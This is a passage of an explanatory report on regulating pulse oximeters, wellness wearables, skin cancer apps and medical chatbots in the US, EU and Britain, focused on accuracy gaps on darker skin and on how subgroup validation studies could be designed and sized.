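Better devices would ease the conflict. The number of volunteers needed grows with the square of the variation between people, so halving that variation would cut the number to a quarter. Regulators could also require a count of missed cases in addition to the gap in mean error. At least 900 of the 3,000 pairs of readings would have an SaO2 between 80% and 90%. A manufacturer could count how many of these the device displayed as 94% or more in each skin tone group and print the result, at almost no extra cost. The FDA instead recommends an inverse prediction plot, which shows the range of true values that may lie behind each reading. The plot is useful to a specialist, but a nurse or a patient at home would find a count of missed cases easier to understand.

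The draft's looser limit at low oxygen deserves as much scrutiny. It accepts a gap of up to 3.5 points between an SaO2 of 70% and 85%, presumably because errors on dark skin grow as oxygen falls. On the assumptions in the table, a device with a true gap of 2.5 points in that range would pass about 83% of the time. Among patients with an SaO2 of 85%, if that device has no mean error on light skin and a scatter of 2.5 points, it would show more than 92% for about 0.3% of light-skinned patients and 3.6% of dark-skinned patients. The device would miss few people in either group, but a missed reading is most dangerous for people this seriously short of oxygen.

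### Oximeters already in use

The draft guidance would not require manufacturers to retest oximeters already on sale, even once it is final. The FDA recommends that manufacturers of cleared devices collect and submit data on skin tone, and it offers incentives to do so. If a manufacturer changes only the labeling, the FDA generally intends to review the new data within 30 days, and a successful device would go on the public list. The agency would sometimes accept data from ordinary medical care in place of a laboratory study. It expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without significant changes to their hardware or software.

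This approach will probably reach the best devices first, because their manufacturers have the most to gain from the label. A company that suspects its product would fail has little reason to test it. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), the consumer group Public Citizen's comment on the draft, opens with a review by Parr and colleagues of 15 studies, all of oximeters that hospitals were already using. If regulators act only on new devices, the harm those studies describe will last as long as hospitals keep the old ones.

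The draft does give reviewers a way to stop old errors from passing to new products. A manufacturer seeking clearance by comparison with an older device would report how both devices perform across skin tones. But if a change doesn't affect the optics, signal processing or SpO2 calculation, the manufacturer might still not need a new study on people.

Labels are another weakness of the draft. The American Medical Association objected that it encourages manufacturers to advertise a good result but does not require them to disclose a bad one, and asked for explicit warnings on devices known to be inaccurate in some groups. Under the draft, every label would carry a general warning that skin tone may affect accuracy. A device that failed the test and one that was never tested would both carry this warning and lack the favorable statement, so a buyer could not tell them apart by their labels.

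Manufacturers' claims need careful reading for the same reason. When Masimo announced that its oximeters were accurate in every skin tone group, the evidence was an analysis of 50 intensive care patients. Even if those patients had been split evenly among three groups and had varied no more than healthy volunteers, the uncertainty in the gap between two groups would be about ±1.0 point, so the measured gap would have to be below half a point to show that the true gap was under 1.5 points. "Accurate across all skin tones" can mean that each group met the A_RMS limit, that nobody found a significant difference, or that the gap was inside a margin. Only the last is evidence of equal performance, and a buyer can check it only if the company publishes the margin, the confidence interval and the number of people with dark skin.

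Courts offer another route to change. US law treats a device as misbranded if its labeling is misleading or lacks adequate warnings, and the FDA can ask the company to recall it. Medical Brief describes private legal action against manufacturers and resellers for misrepresentation, and state legislation to stop insurers from denying coverage on the basis of SpO2 levels. The suit by Roots Community Health, the Oakland clinic, led three companies to add warnings. Such suits can reach old products, which the FDA's draft mostly leaves alone. But a warning that a device may be wrong doesn't make it more accurate or indicate how large the error is.

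AdvaMed also warned that if home oximeters face the same tests as hospital models, manufacturers may choose to avoid the tests by selling the devices as wellness products, which the FDA does not review. A demanding standard could then leave more people with unreviewed devices.

### Britain's route

In Britain, concern about the oximeters that the health service had sent to patients' homes led the government's health research funder to commission EXAKT. The government had also asked Margaret Whitehead, a public health professor, to chair an independent review of equity in medical devices. The review, published in March 2024, covered optical devices, devices that use AI and genetic risk scores. The reviewers found extensive evidence that oximeters perform worse on darker skin. They found no studies showing that this had harmed patients in the health service, but considered the potential for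 harm clear. They wanted new oximeters to be approved only with enough clinical data to show that they are accurate on darker skin. The government supported the review's aims in its response.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is not well placed to enforce that by itself because it does not approve medical devices directly. In January 2026 the EXAKT researchers wrote that market approval was expected to include compliance with the international standard, but that compliance was not mandatory. An editorial published with their study said that regulation must catch up with the science (BMJ Group, 2026). The new edition of the standard, published three months later, gives British regulators a ready-made test of skin tone differences.

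The health service can also apply pressure as a buyer. The models it had supplied to patients differed so much in EXAKT that a buyer could have avoided the worst one by asking for false negative rates by skin tone before signing a contract, without waiting for a regulator to set a margin.

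## Which rules reach consumer apps and wearables

The FDA's draft guidance and the new international standard cover oximeters sold for medical purposes. A hiker's fingertip clip or a watch's blood oxygen feature can use the same kind of sensor without having to pass the tests in either document. The rules for a product depend mostly on its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for.

### One oximeter, two boxes

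US law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. A product counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body.

Identical fingertip oximeters can face different FDA rules if they are sold for different uses. If the box offers to help people with lung disease track their oxygen, the manufacturer needs FDA clearance, even if drugstores sell the oximeter without a prescription. If the box offers to help hikers and amateur pilots, the FDA files the oximeter under separate product codes for sporting, aviation and wellness use and does not review it before it goes on sale. The draft oximeter guidance leaves those codes out, so the study of 150 volunteers and the limits on the skin tone gap would apply only to the first oximeter. The draft also recommends a prominent statement on medical oximeters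 that they are for medical purposes, so a shopper who knows to look for it could tell the two apart.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy revised on January 6, 2026, covers low-risk products meant only for general wellness, such as fitness, sleep or stress management. The FDA does not check whether these products are legally devices. If they are, it does not enforce the requirements on clearance, labeling, manufacturing quality or reporting of problems. Congress also changed the legal definition of a device in 2016, so software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease no longer counts as one.

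"Low risk" mostly refers to direct physical harm. A product doesn't qualify if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses something hazardous such as a laser. The FDA mentions inaccuracy as a risk of exercise-tracking software, but concludes that the technology is safe enough when the maker doesn't claim anything about disease. That reasoning works if people treat the numbers as exercise data, but less well if they use them to decide whether to see a doctor.

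### What changed in 2026

Until recently, the FDA treated some measurements as medical whatever the maker said. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wearable estimated users' blood pressure daily without FDA clearance. The 2026 policy departs from that position, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). A wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation from outside the body can now count as a wellness product if its maker intends the numbers solely for wellness.

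The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

To qualify for the exemption, the maker can't mention a specific disease or a diagnostic threshold, recommend treatment, or claim that the product is "medical grade". If the product displays values that look like the ones doctors use, the maker must have validated them. But the FDA has not defined validation, and Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said at a town hall on the policy that there are "no specific requirements" for it. A company can rely on its own tests, and the agency encourages it to consider existing standards and to publish the results. If the company doesn't publish them,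 the FDA may ask for a summary.

The policy does not mention skin tone. A company could therefore test its watch on a dozen light-skinned volunteers, keep the results to itself, and probably still meet the conditions.

Wellness products may also send some health notifications. Deoras explained that a notification can use a clinical threshold as long as it doesn't display the number or name a condition. His example was a message that the user's resting heart rate has been high and that they should check with a doctor if this is unexpected. By the same reasoning, a watch could presumably tell its wearer that their blood oxygen had been low, using a 90% cutoff that the wearer never sees. This would effectively be a diagnostic test, with a false negative rate. If the watch read high on dark skin, dark-skinned wearers would get the message less often than light-skinned wearers with the same SaO2.

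### Four products

The line between wellness and medicine is easier to see in particular products. The table gives the current position in the United States.

| Product | What the maker typically says it is for | FDA review before sale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingertip oximeter sold for sport | Exercise and hiking | No |
| Smartwatch that shows blood oxygen | Wellness | No, unless the maker adds a medical claim |
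| App that rates a mole's cancer risk | Spotting possible skin cancer | Yes |
| General chatbot asked about a rash | Answering questions of all kinds | No, but its legal status is unsettled |

The sport oximeter almost exactly matches one of the FDA's examples, a portable product that monitors pulse and oxygen saturation "during exercise and hiking". The FDA's examples of a wrist wearable and a sensor for elite athletes require the values to be validated. The hiking example doesn't include this condition, though the policy's general rule on clinical values would presumably apply. A seller who advertised the same product for COVID-19 or lung disease would lose the exemption, though the FDA would have to notice the advertisement to enforce this.

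A smartwatch can have both medical features that the FDA reviews and wellness features that it does not. The draft oximeter guidance describes a wellness oximeter whose readings feed into a separate medical feature, such as a notification of possible sleep apnea. The FDA would review the notification and could consider how the oximeter affects it, but the blood oxygen number on the watch's main screen could remain a wellness feature. An FDA-cleared feature on a watch therefore doesn't show that the agency reviewed the watch's other readings.

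The mole app is clearly a device, because rating melanoma risk is part of diagnosing a disease. The wellness policy, by contrast, exempts software that reminds people to stay out of the sun when ultraviolet light is strong, even if the maker says this may help reduce the risk of skin cancer. A company could sell a sun reminder without review but would need FDA authorization to add a button that rates moles. Congress also exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software for patients or software that analyzes medical images.

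### A watch that passes the old test

In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*, Browne, Bernstein and Bickler (2025) tested a Samsung Galaxy S9+ phone and a Galaxy Watch 4 against the FDA's 2013 recommendations. The phone has its own red and infrared lamps for measuring oxygen. The researchers tested each device on 12 healthy volunteers using the usual low-oxygen laboratory test.

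The phone's A_RMS was 2.6% and the watch's was 1.8%, both within the FDA's 3% limit. The watch did better than most of the cheap fingertip clips that Leeb and colleagues tested. The phone and watch results are good evidence that a consumer product can measure oxygen well under very favorable conditions. The volunteers kept their arms still on boards, and a technician tightened the watch strap. The researchers dropped 28 watch readings, about a tenth of the total, because they arrived more than 15 seconds after the blood sample.

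Three of the 12 people in each group had Fitzpatrick types V or VI according to a questionnaire, and only one person in the watch group had type VI. By the formula used earlier for small studies, the uncertainty in the gap between three people and nine is about ±2 points. The researchers reported a single A_RMS for everyone, which could hide a gap of that size. Suppose the watch had a scatter of 1.5 points, no mean error on the nine lighter-skinned volunteers and a mean error of 2 points on the other three. The pooled figure would be

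A_RMS = √(1.5² + 0.25 × 2²) = 1.8

This matches the published result. The figure for the three darker-skinned volunteers would be 2.5%, which is also under the limit. Yet at an SaO2 of 91%, this imaginary watch would show more than 94% for about 2% of people with lighter skin and 25% of people with darker skin. Nothing in the study suggests that the real watch has such a gap, but the study could not rule one out. Browne and colleagues call for more testing on darker skin and note a lack of evidence on whether ordinary users can get readings this accurate from a watch.

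### The FDA's advice on AI devices

An AI product that counts as a medical device must go through the usual routes to market, mainly 510(k) clearance. In January 2025, on the same day as the oximeter draft, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers report how a product performs in subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change* (2025) lists the draft's key concerns as transparency, the reduction of bias, and the risk that a program relies on correlations with no plausible biological basis. The program that changed its melanoma diagnosis when Attia and Mukherjee repainted the surrounding skin is an example of that last risk.

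For a skin app, this draft is weaker than the oximeter draft. It applies to AI devices of every kind, so it sets no margin for the gap between groups and no minimum number of people with dark skin. A manufacturer could report a false negative rate for dark skin based on five cancers and still follow the advice. Finalizing the draft is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor, ahead of the oximeter guidance.

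### Chatbots

These rules fit generative AI poorly, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list. The FDA reports about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices, but none appears to use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. People who show a chatbot a photo of a rash are therefore using a product the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

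In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting on its own, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

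A single chatbot can fall almost anywhere on these scales, depending on its answer. If it tells someone that a rash may be eczema and lists other possibilities, it is giving information, and a mistake may mean a few weeks of itching. If it tells someone that a dark spot under a toenail is a bruise and needs no attention, it is directing the person away from a doctor, and the spot may be a melanoma. The maker may not have planned either answer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the paper raises the possibility of tighter controls on products for patients, who are less able than clinicians to spot an error.

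The paper's two scales measure the risk of a device, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. The FDA does say that the company selling a finished device has to evaluate it, even if another company built the underlying model. A start-up that builds a mole checker on top of a general chatbot would therefore need to test the mole checker. The chatbot's maker, who advertises a general assistant, might not need to test the same function, although far more people may use it. This gap matters for darker skin because, in the test by Bhagwat and colleagues, Gemini left the correct diagnosis off its list for more than half of the cancers on dark skin.

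The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterward. Monitoring works when someone learns the correct diagnosis and reports it to the manufacturer. A hospital can compare an AI reading with a later biopsy, but a person reassured by an app may never have a biopsy, or may have one a year later and not connect it with the app. Errors that are more common on dark skin could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, as they did with oximeters.

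More than 500 comments arrived by early November, with sharply different advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI another top priority for fiscal 2027. Covington notes that the agency's earlier work on AI devices began with a 2019 discussion paper and took years to produce its key guidance.

### Europe and Britain

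The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's stated purpose, and it excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Sport oximeters and wellness watches are therefore largely exempt from medical review, as are general chatbots whose makers give them no medical purpose.

The EU is stricter about the mole app. Software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest class, which could reasonably include a melanoma app.

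The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that a notified body must check. Developers must use data that adequately represent the intended users, look for bias in the data, and, where appropriate, state how the system performs on specific groups. These duties are legally binding, unlike the FDA's advice, but they do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they would not apply to a wellness app, because no notified body checks it.

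Great Britain still relies on regulations from 2002, based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. Under the 2002 regulations, a manufacturer can place much medical software in class I, the lowest class, and declare for itself that the product complies. An app's maker could face less scrutiny in Britain than in the EU for the same claim. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more software into higher classes. Britain also accepts many products with European certification.

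### Skin cancer tools on darker skin

Review before sale has not guaranteed good evidence on dark skin. In January 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion and analyzes what scatters back. It is meant for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on suspicious lesions in patients aged 40 or older. In the company's main study it flagged 96% of 224 skin cancers but cleared only 21% of the harmless lesions. Flagging 79% of lesions at random would catch about 79% of cancers, so part of the device's high sensitivity comes from a threshold that flags most lesions.

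The FDA required the company to run another study after launch, in patients who represent the US population, because the earlier studies included few melanomas in some groups. Melanoma is more than 20 times as common in White Americans as in Black Americans, so a study has to be very large or deliberately recruit dark-skinned patients to include enough cases on dark skin. The requirement is a reasonable compromise, but doctors can use the device on dark-skinned patients before anyone knows how many of their melanomas it misses.

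DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyzes magnified images of lesions in patients whom a family doctor has referred for suspected skin cancer. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, approved DERM for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE wanted more data on DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin. Because the health service is the buyer, it can attach such a condition and check the results, which is much harder with an app that people download themselves.

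The Dutch company SkinVision sells an app directly to consumers in Europe that rates the risk of a lesion from a photograph. *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer Screening* (Sangers et al., 2022) reports a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 70% on 785 lesions in the Netherlands. Few people with skin cancer there have dark skin, so the study provides little evidence of how the app performs on it. A European certificate means that the manufacturer met the requirements for its product's class, but it doesn't guarantee that the app was tested on people with dark skin.

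### Arguments over the wellness exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that it gives more people access to oxygen readings. Browne and colleagues point out that medically cleared oximeters remain expensive and that clinics in many poorer countries have few or none. In 2020, an estimated 116 million Galaxy S9 and S10 phones were in use, each with an oxygen sensor its owner had already paid for. If phone and watch makers had to run a 150-person study for every model, some would probably drop the feature. That would have left more people without a reading during the pandemic, when consumer purchases of home oximeters rose by 500% in eight months.

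In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports judging generative AI by how independently it operates and the consequences of its errors, but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

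The case against the exemption is that people act on the readings regardless of the label. A watch shows blood oxygen on the same percentage scale as a hospital monitor, and during the pandemic the English health service told patients at home to seek help at particular percentages. Quality also varies widely. Browne and colleagues describe an emergency room study of three iPhone oximetry products, two of which used only the phone's light and camera. Depending on the product, they detected between 0% and 69% of the readings that a hospital monitor showed as below 94%. The 2026 policy states that falling under the exemption does not establish that a product is safe or effective, but few buyers will read the policy. The FDA advises home oximeter users not to rely on the device alone and to pay attention to their symptoms.

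The exemption is easy to defend for a step counter, where a wrong number does little harm, but harder to defend for blood oxygen, because the errors can mainly affect one group and people outside the company may have no way to find out. The ban on claiming clinical accuracy also makes it harder for a careful company to advertise that its watch is better than a careless competitor's. Because the FDA doesn't enforce its reporting rules for these products, a manufacturer that learns its watch missed someone's low oxygen doesn't have to tell the agency.

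## What subgroup validation should require of a consumer diagnostic app

Subgroup validation means testing a product separately in each group of its intended users, with enough people in each group to support a conclusion. No regulator has yet fully specified what this should involve for an app that people use on themselves. The closest US rules are in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), an FDA order on skin cancer devices that took effect in April 2026. The FDA moved two older devices into the 510(k) route and attached conditions, including testing on the skin types of the intended patients. But only doctors trained in skin cancer may use those devices, and the FDA wrote that it had not authorized any phone or web app that gives the public diagnostic information about skin lesions.

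NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) sets out what data the maker of DERM, an AI tool for suspected skin cancers, should collect during the tool's three years of provisional use in England.

Three other sets of recommendations apply more widely. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on the data behind medical AI, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. All three are voluntary.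 TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI also cover only reporting, so researchers can follow them with a weak study as long as they describe its weaknesses.

Each requirement in the table responds to a failure of oximeters or skin programs. The last column marks the parts that go beyond existing rules and advice, which are inferences from those failures.

| Requirement | Who already asks for something like it | What is inference |
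| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured skin tone, not race | The FDA, in its oximeter draft; NICE accepts Fitzpatrick type | An instrument reading beside the lesion |
| Results per group at the app's actual threshold | The FDA, in its 2026 order; Alderman and colleagues; Collins and colleagues | Tying every group's result to that threshold |
| Missed cases and false alarms | The FDA, in its 2026 order | Refusing a pooled score as the main result |
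| A margin fixed in advance | The FDA, for oximeters only, in a draft | Any margin for an app |
| Enough confirmed cases per group | Collins and colleagues and Sounderajah and colleagues want the study size explained | A minimum for each group |
| Real users' diseases and phones | Alderman and colleagues; Sounderajah and colleagues | Several phones for each lesion |
| Photographs taken by users | The FDA wants realistic conditions, but for doctors | Users working without help |
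| Rejected images, by group | NICE wants the number and the reasons | Separate rates by skin tone |
| Retesting after updates | The FDA, for significant changes | Group results for every version |
| Monitoring after release | The FDA; NICE; Alderman and colleagues | Following up people whom the app reassured |
| Published results and a plain label | The FDA, in its 2026 order; Collins and colleagues | Counts that a layperson can read |

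### Skin tone, thresholds and errors

A company that sorts participants by race can fill the "Black" group with people of medium skin tone. A validation study should therefore use an instrument to measure skin tone as the individual typology angle (ITA), on the skin beside the lesion. It should also record race, which can expose problems unrelated to pigment, such as a different mix of diseases across racial groups.

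The instruments cost up to $10,000 each, which a company can manage. The main study of DermaSensor, the handheld skin cancer device, ran at 22 centers, according to OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection*, and equipping all of them would have cost at most $220,000. Users won't have an instrument at home, which is a harder problem because they need to know which group's results apply to them. The app could ask them to pick a Monk shade. Participants in the validation study would pick one too, and comparing their choices with their ITAs would show how often people choose wrongly. NICE has moved away from instruments in its plan for DERM. An earlier version described spectrophotometry, an instrument measurement of color, as the ideal, while the current version lists Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale.

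The next two requirements concern what the company reports for each group. The HAM 10000 program had a better AUC than its rivals but still missed nearly every cancer at its developers' threshold. AUC compares scores within a group, so it may not reveal a shift in the whole group's scores. Suppose an app flags any lesion that scores above 0.5. On light skin, cancers score 0.7 on average and harmless lesions 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. On dark skin, every score is 0.1 lower. The AUC is 0.97 in both groups, but the app misses 9% of cancers on light skin and 25% on dark skin.

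A company could argue that its app should not fail because of a poorly chosen threshold, since a lower one for darker skin would close this gap. That may be a good fix, but the company would have to make it before the test, and the app would have to know each user's skin tone. Alderman and colleagues want developers who use different thresholds for different groups to explain how they set them. They do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still dispute whether the methods are valid.

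A single accuracy figure is even less informative than AUC. If 20 of 1,000 users have cancer, an app that tells everyone they don't have it is 98% accurate. Missed cases and false alarms can move in opposite directions, as they did in the English study of home oximeters. App makers could easily report both. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports both for ChatGPT and three skin apps, which on average correctly identified 46.6% of malignant lesions and 72.1% of benign ones.

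Reporting two error rates for several groups and diseases involves many comparisons, and some can show gaps by chance. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one apparent gap is 64% even if the app works equally well for everyone. The usual solution is to choose a few comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory. Alderman and colleagues similarly recommend that developers name the groups at risk in advance, then search the other groups for unexpected gaps. For a skin cancer app, the main comparison should be missed cancers on light and dark skin.

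### A margin and enough confirmed cancers

The company should set the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity between subgroups before the study begins, as the FDA's draft guidance on oximeters does for mean error. Otherwise, a small study could pass just by finding no significant difference.

Any margin permits some harm, and an app could meet it by being equally bad for everyone. Requiring a minimum sensitivity as well would solve the second problem. In its 2026 order, the FDA asks for a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, or a clinical reason for accepting less. One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%. That rule would be far stricter, because an app whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would pass only about one time in 40. An app with a true sensitivity of 95% would need to be tested on about 238 cancers to have an 80% chance of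 passing.

How large a difference between groups to accept is a judgment about patients. A margin of 5 points below a sensitivity of 90% would let the app miss up to 15 of every 100 cancers in one group and 10 in the other.

The number of cancers needed follows from the sensitivity and the precision required. To know a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, a study needs

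n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 cancers in each group.

Showing that two groups differ by less than 5 points takes more, because both measurements are uncertain and the study needs a good chance of succeeding. If the true sensitivities are equal, the test is one-sided at 2.5%, and the company wants an 80% chance of passing, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 565 cancers in each group.

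These are counts of cancers, not people. If 2% of users have skin cancer, finding 139 cases takes about 6,950 users in each group.

| Confirmed cancers per group | Uncertainty in each group's sensitivity | Chance of showing a gap under 5 points | Users per group if 2% have cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | ±8.5 points | 13% | 2,400 |
| 139 | ±5.0 points | 28% | 6,950 |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 53% | 15,000 |
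| 565 | ±2.5 points | 80% | 28,250 |

The first row matches the DDI image collection, which has 48 cancers on dark skin. Studies of real products have often had no more than that. DermaSensor's main study included 224 cancers, and 72% of its patients had Fitzpatrick types I to III. If cancers had been equally common in the other patients, that group would have had only about 63. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* reports a small trial of a phone app that flagged 9 of 10 cancers and precancers, a sensitivity of 90% with a confidence interval of 55.5% to 99.8%.

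Loosening the margin to 10 points would cut the requirement to about 141 cancers per group, close to the number needed for ±5-point precision anyway. But an app that missed 15% of cancers on dark skin and 10% on light skin would have about a 25% chance of passing, compared with 2.5% under the stricter margin.

The cases also have to be confirmed, but doctors can't cut out 6,811 harmless spots to prove that they are harmless. The FDA's advisers in 2022 generally wanted a biopsy as the reference standard, though some accepted agreement among experts for certain benign lesions. A workable design would have a dermatologist examine every participant in person, biopsy any lesion that looks suspicious or that the app flags, and check the remaining lesions again a year later.

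Expert agreement based only on photographs is a riskier reference standard for dark skin. *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds* tested a program that sorts patients' photographs of surgical wounds by urgency. Images of dark skin made up 29% of the test set but only 14% of the images in which clinicians recorded redness or discoloration, so clinicians recorded these signs about 2.5 times as often per image of light skin. Some of that difference may be real, but redness is also harder to see on dark skin. A program that misses the same signs as the clinicians is scored as correct. When the program judged that a wound needed no priority review, it was right 95% of the time on dark skin and 91% on light skin, but the researchers urge caution in interpreting those figures.

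### Phones, users and rejected images

Because accuracy depends on the mix of diseases among the people tested, a study should recruit those who would use the app, most of whom have rashes or harmless spots.

Subgroup validation should also use the phones that the app's users have. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* reports DERM's results on nearly the same set of lesions photographed with three phones. For basal cell carcinoma, sensitivity was about 95% with every phone, but the false alarm rate was 58% with an iPhone 6S and 46% with a Samsung, a difference due largely to the phone. For melanoma, sensitivity was 100% with two of the phones and 93% with an iPhone 11, but that difference is a single missed melanoma, which is too little evidence to conclude that the phone mattered.

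No company can test every new phone, but it can test several in one study. Finding patients with confirmed diagnoses is the expensive part, and photographing each lesion with another phone takes only a few minutes. The company could include the oldest and cheapest models it supports and block the app on models where it performs badly. The FDA already wants makers of doctors' devices to plan compatibility tests for the hardware they support.

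Participants should take the photographs themselves, since the studies that Tjiu and Lu pooled found lower accuracy with smartphones than in specialist clinics. In the small trial of a phone app, only 22 of 50 patients managed to use it alone, and another 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative.

The main result should come from the user's own photograph, because it determines the advice the user gets. Developers may object that this mixes the program's errors with the user's mistakes in taking the photograph, which they can't fix. A study can separate the two if the participant and a trained member of staff each photograph the same lesion. There is also evidence that people photograph their skin well. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* rated 85% of 71 patients' eczema photographs as good and 9% as bad. However, most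 of those patients had taken the pictures to show a doctor, and a patch of eczema is easier to photograph than a small mole.

Many apps reject photographs that are too poor to judge. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that Freeman and colleagues reviewed nine studies of six skin apps and found high rates of images that the apps could not evaluate. If a company drops those images from its analysis, it can report equal sensitivity for two groups even when the app flags a much smaller share of cancers in one of them. Suppose an app catches 90% of the cancers in the photographs it accepts, but rejects 5% of cancer photographs on light skin and 20% on dark skin. It flags about 86 of every 100 people with cancer who have light skin and 72 of every 100 who have dark skin, but the company can report 90% sensitivity for both groups.

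There are reasons to expect such a difference. SkinVision's app checks whether a photograph is sharp and centered and whether the lesion stands out, according to *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*. A dark lesion stands out less on dark skin. In the small trial, the app could not assess two lesions because they had too little pigment for it to distinguish them from the surrounding skin.

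Direct evidence is limited. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022) tested a program that judges the quality of patients' photographs. Its AUC was 0.794 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.751 for types IV to VI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group with types IV to VI had only 63 images. *Beyond Blur* (2026), which describes a newer quality checker, lists testing on a better balance of skin types as future work.

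For people with cancer in each group, companies should report how many the app flagged, reassured or never assessed, after any retakes. They should not count every rejected photograph as a missed cancer, because refusing a blurred image is safer than guessing, and the user can take another or see a doctor. Counting rejections as misses might also lead companies to lower their quality checks to improve the figures.

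### Updates and monitoring

A finding that an app is fair across skin tones applies only to the version the company tested. Even adding a few examples to the prompt changed how well OpenFlamingo detected cancer on each skin tone. Under the FDA's 2026 order, a company that changes its training data or threshold would probably need a new clearance, unless the FDA had approved a plan for such changes in advance. NICE wants to know which version of DERM a study tested and how the company will monitor later ones.

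A company that updates its app every few weeks cannot find hundreds of new cancer patients each time, and a rule that required it would also block improvements. The company can instead keep the photographs from its validation study and run each new version on them, which takes hours. Testing both versions on the same photographs also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose that, out of 565 cancers, a new version catches 12 that the old one missed but misses 30 that the old one caught. Sensitivity has fallen by 3.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about ±2.2. With two separate sets of 565 cancers, the uncertainty would be about ±3.5, so the fall might have been due to chance.

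A company that tests repeatedly on the same images will gradually tune its program to them. To limit this, an outside body could hold the images, return only the results, and replace some of the images each year. A start-up that builds its app on another company's chatbot also needs a contract that lets it keep using the version it tested, because the chatbot may change without the start-up's involvement.

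In the small trial, 15 of the 28 people whose harmless lesions the app rated as low risk would have canceled their doctor's appointment. Someone with a missed melanoma might do the same and, like most oximeter users, never notice the error, so the company has to look for missed cancers among people whose lesions the app rated as low risk.

If the app has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 2% of users have cancer, about one in 390 users it reassures has a missed cancer. Finding ten missed cancers therefore means following about 3,900 reassured users. A company can't do this by emailing them, because many won't answer and some won't yet have a diagnosis. Linking to a cancer registry would work better, and NICE suggests England's as a source of data on DERM. Having dermatologists review the app's photographs, as SkinVision did, is faster, but it will miss any cancer that also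 looks harmless to the dermatologist.

Linking raises a serious privacy objection because the company would hold a file that joins people's names, skin tone and cancer diagnoses. Alderman and colleagues warn that detailed records can endanger people in groups that already face discrimination, and suggest providing only aggregate data where individuals might be at risk. The registry could do the matching itself and return only counts for each group.

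### Publishing the results

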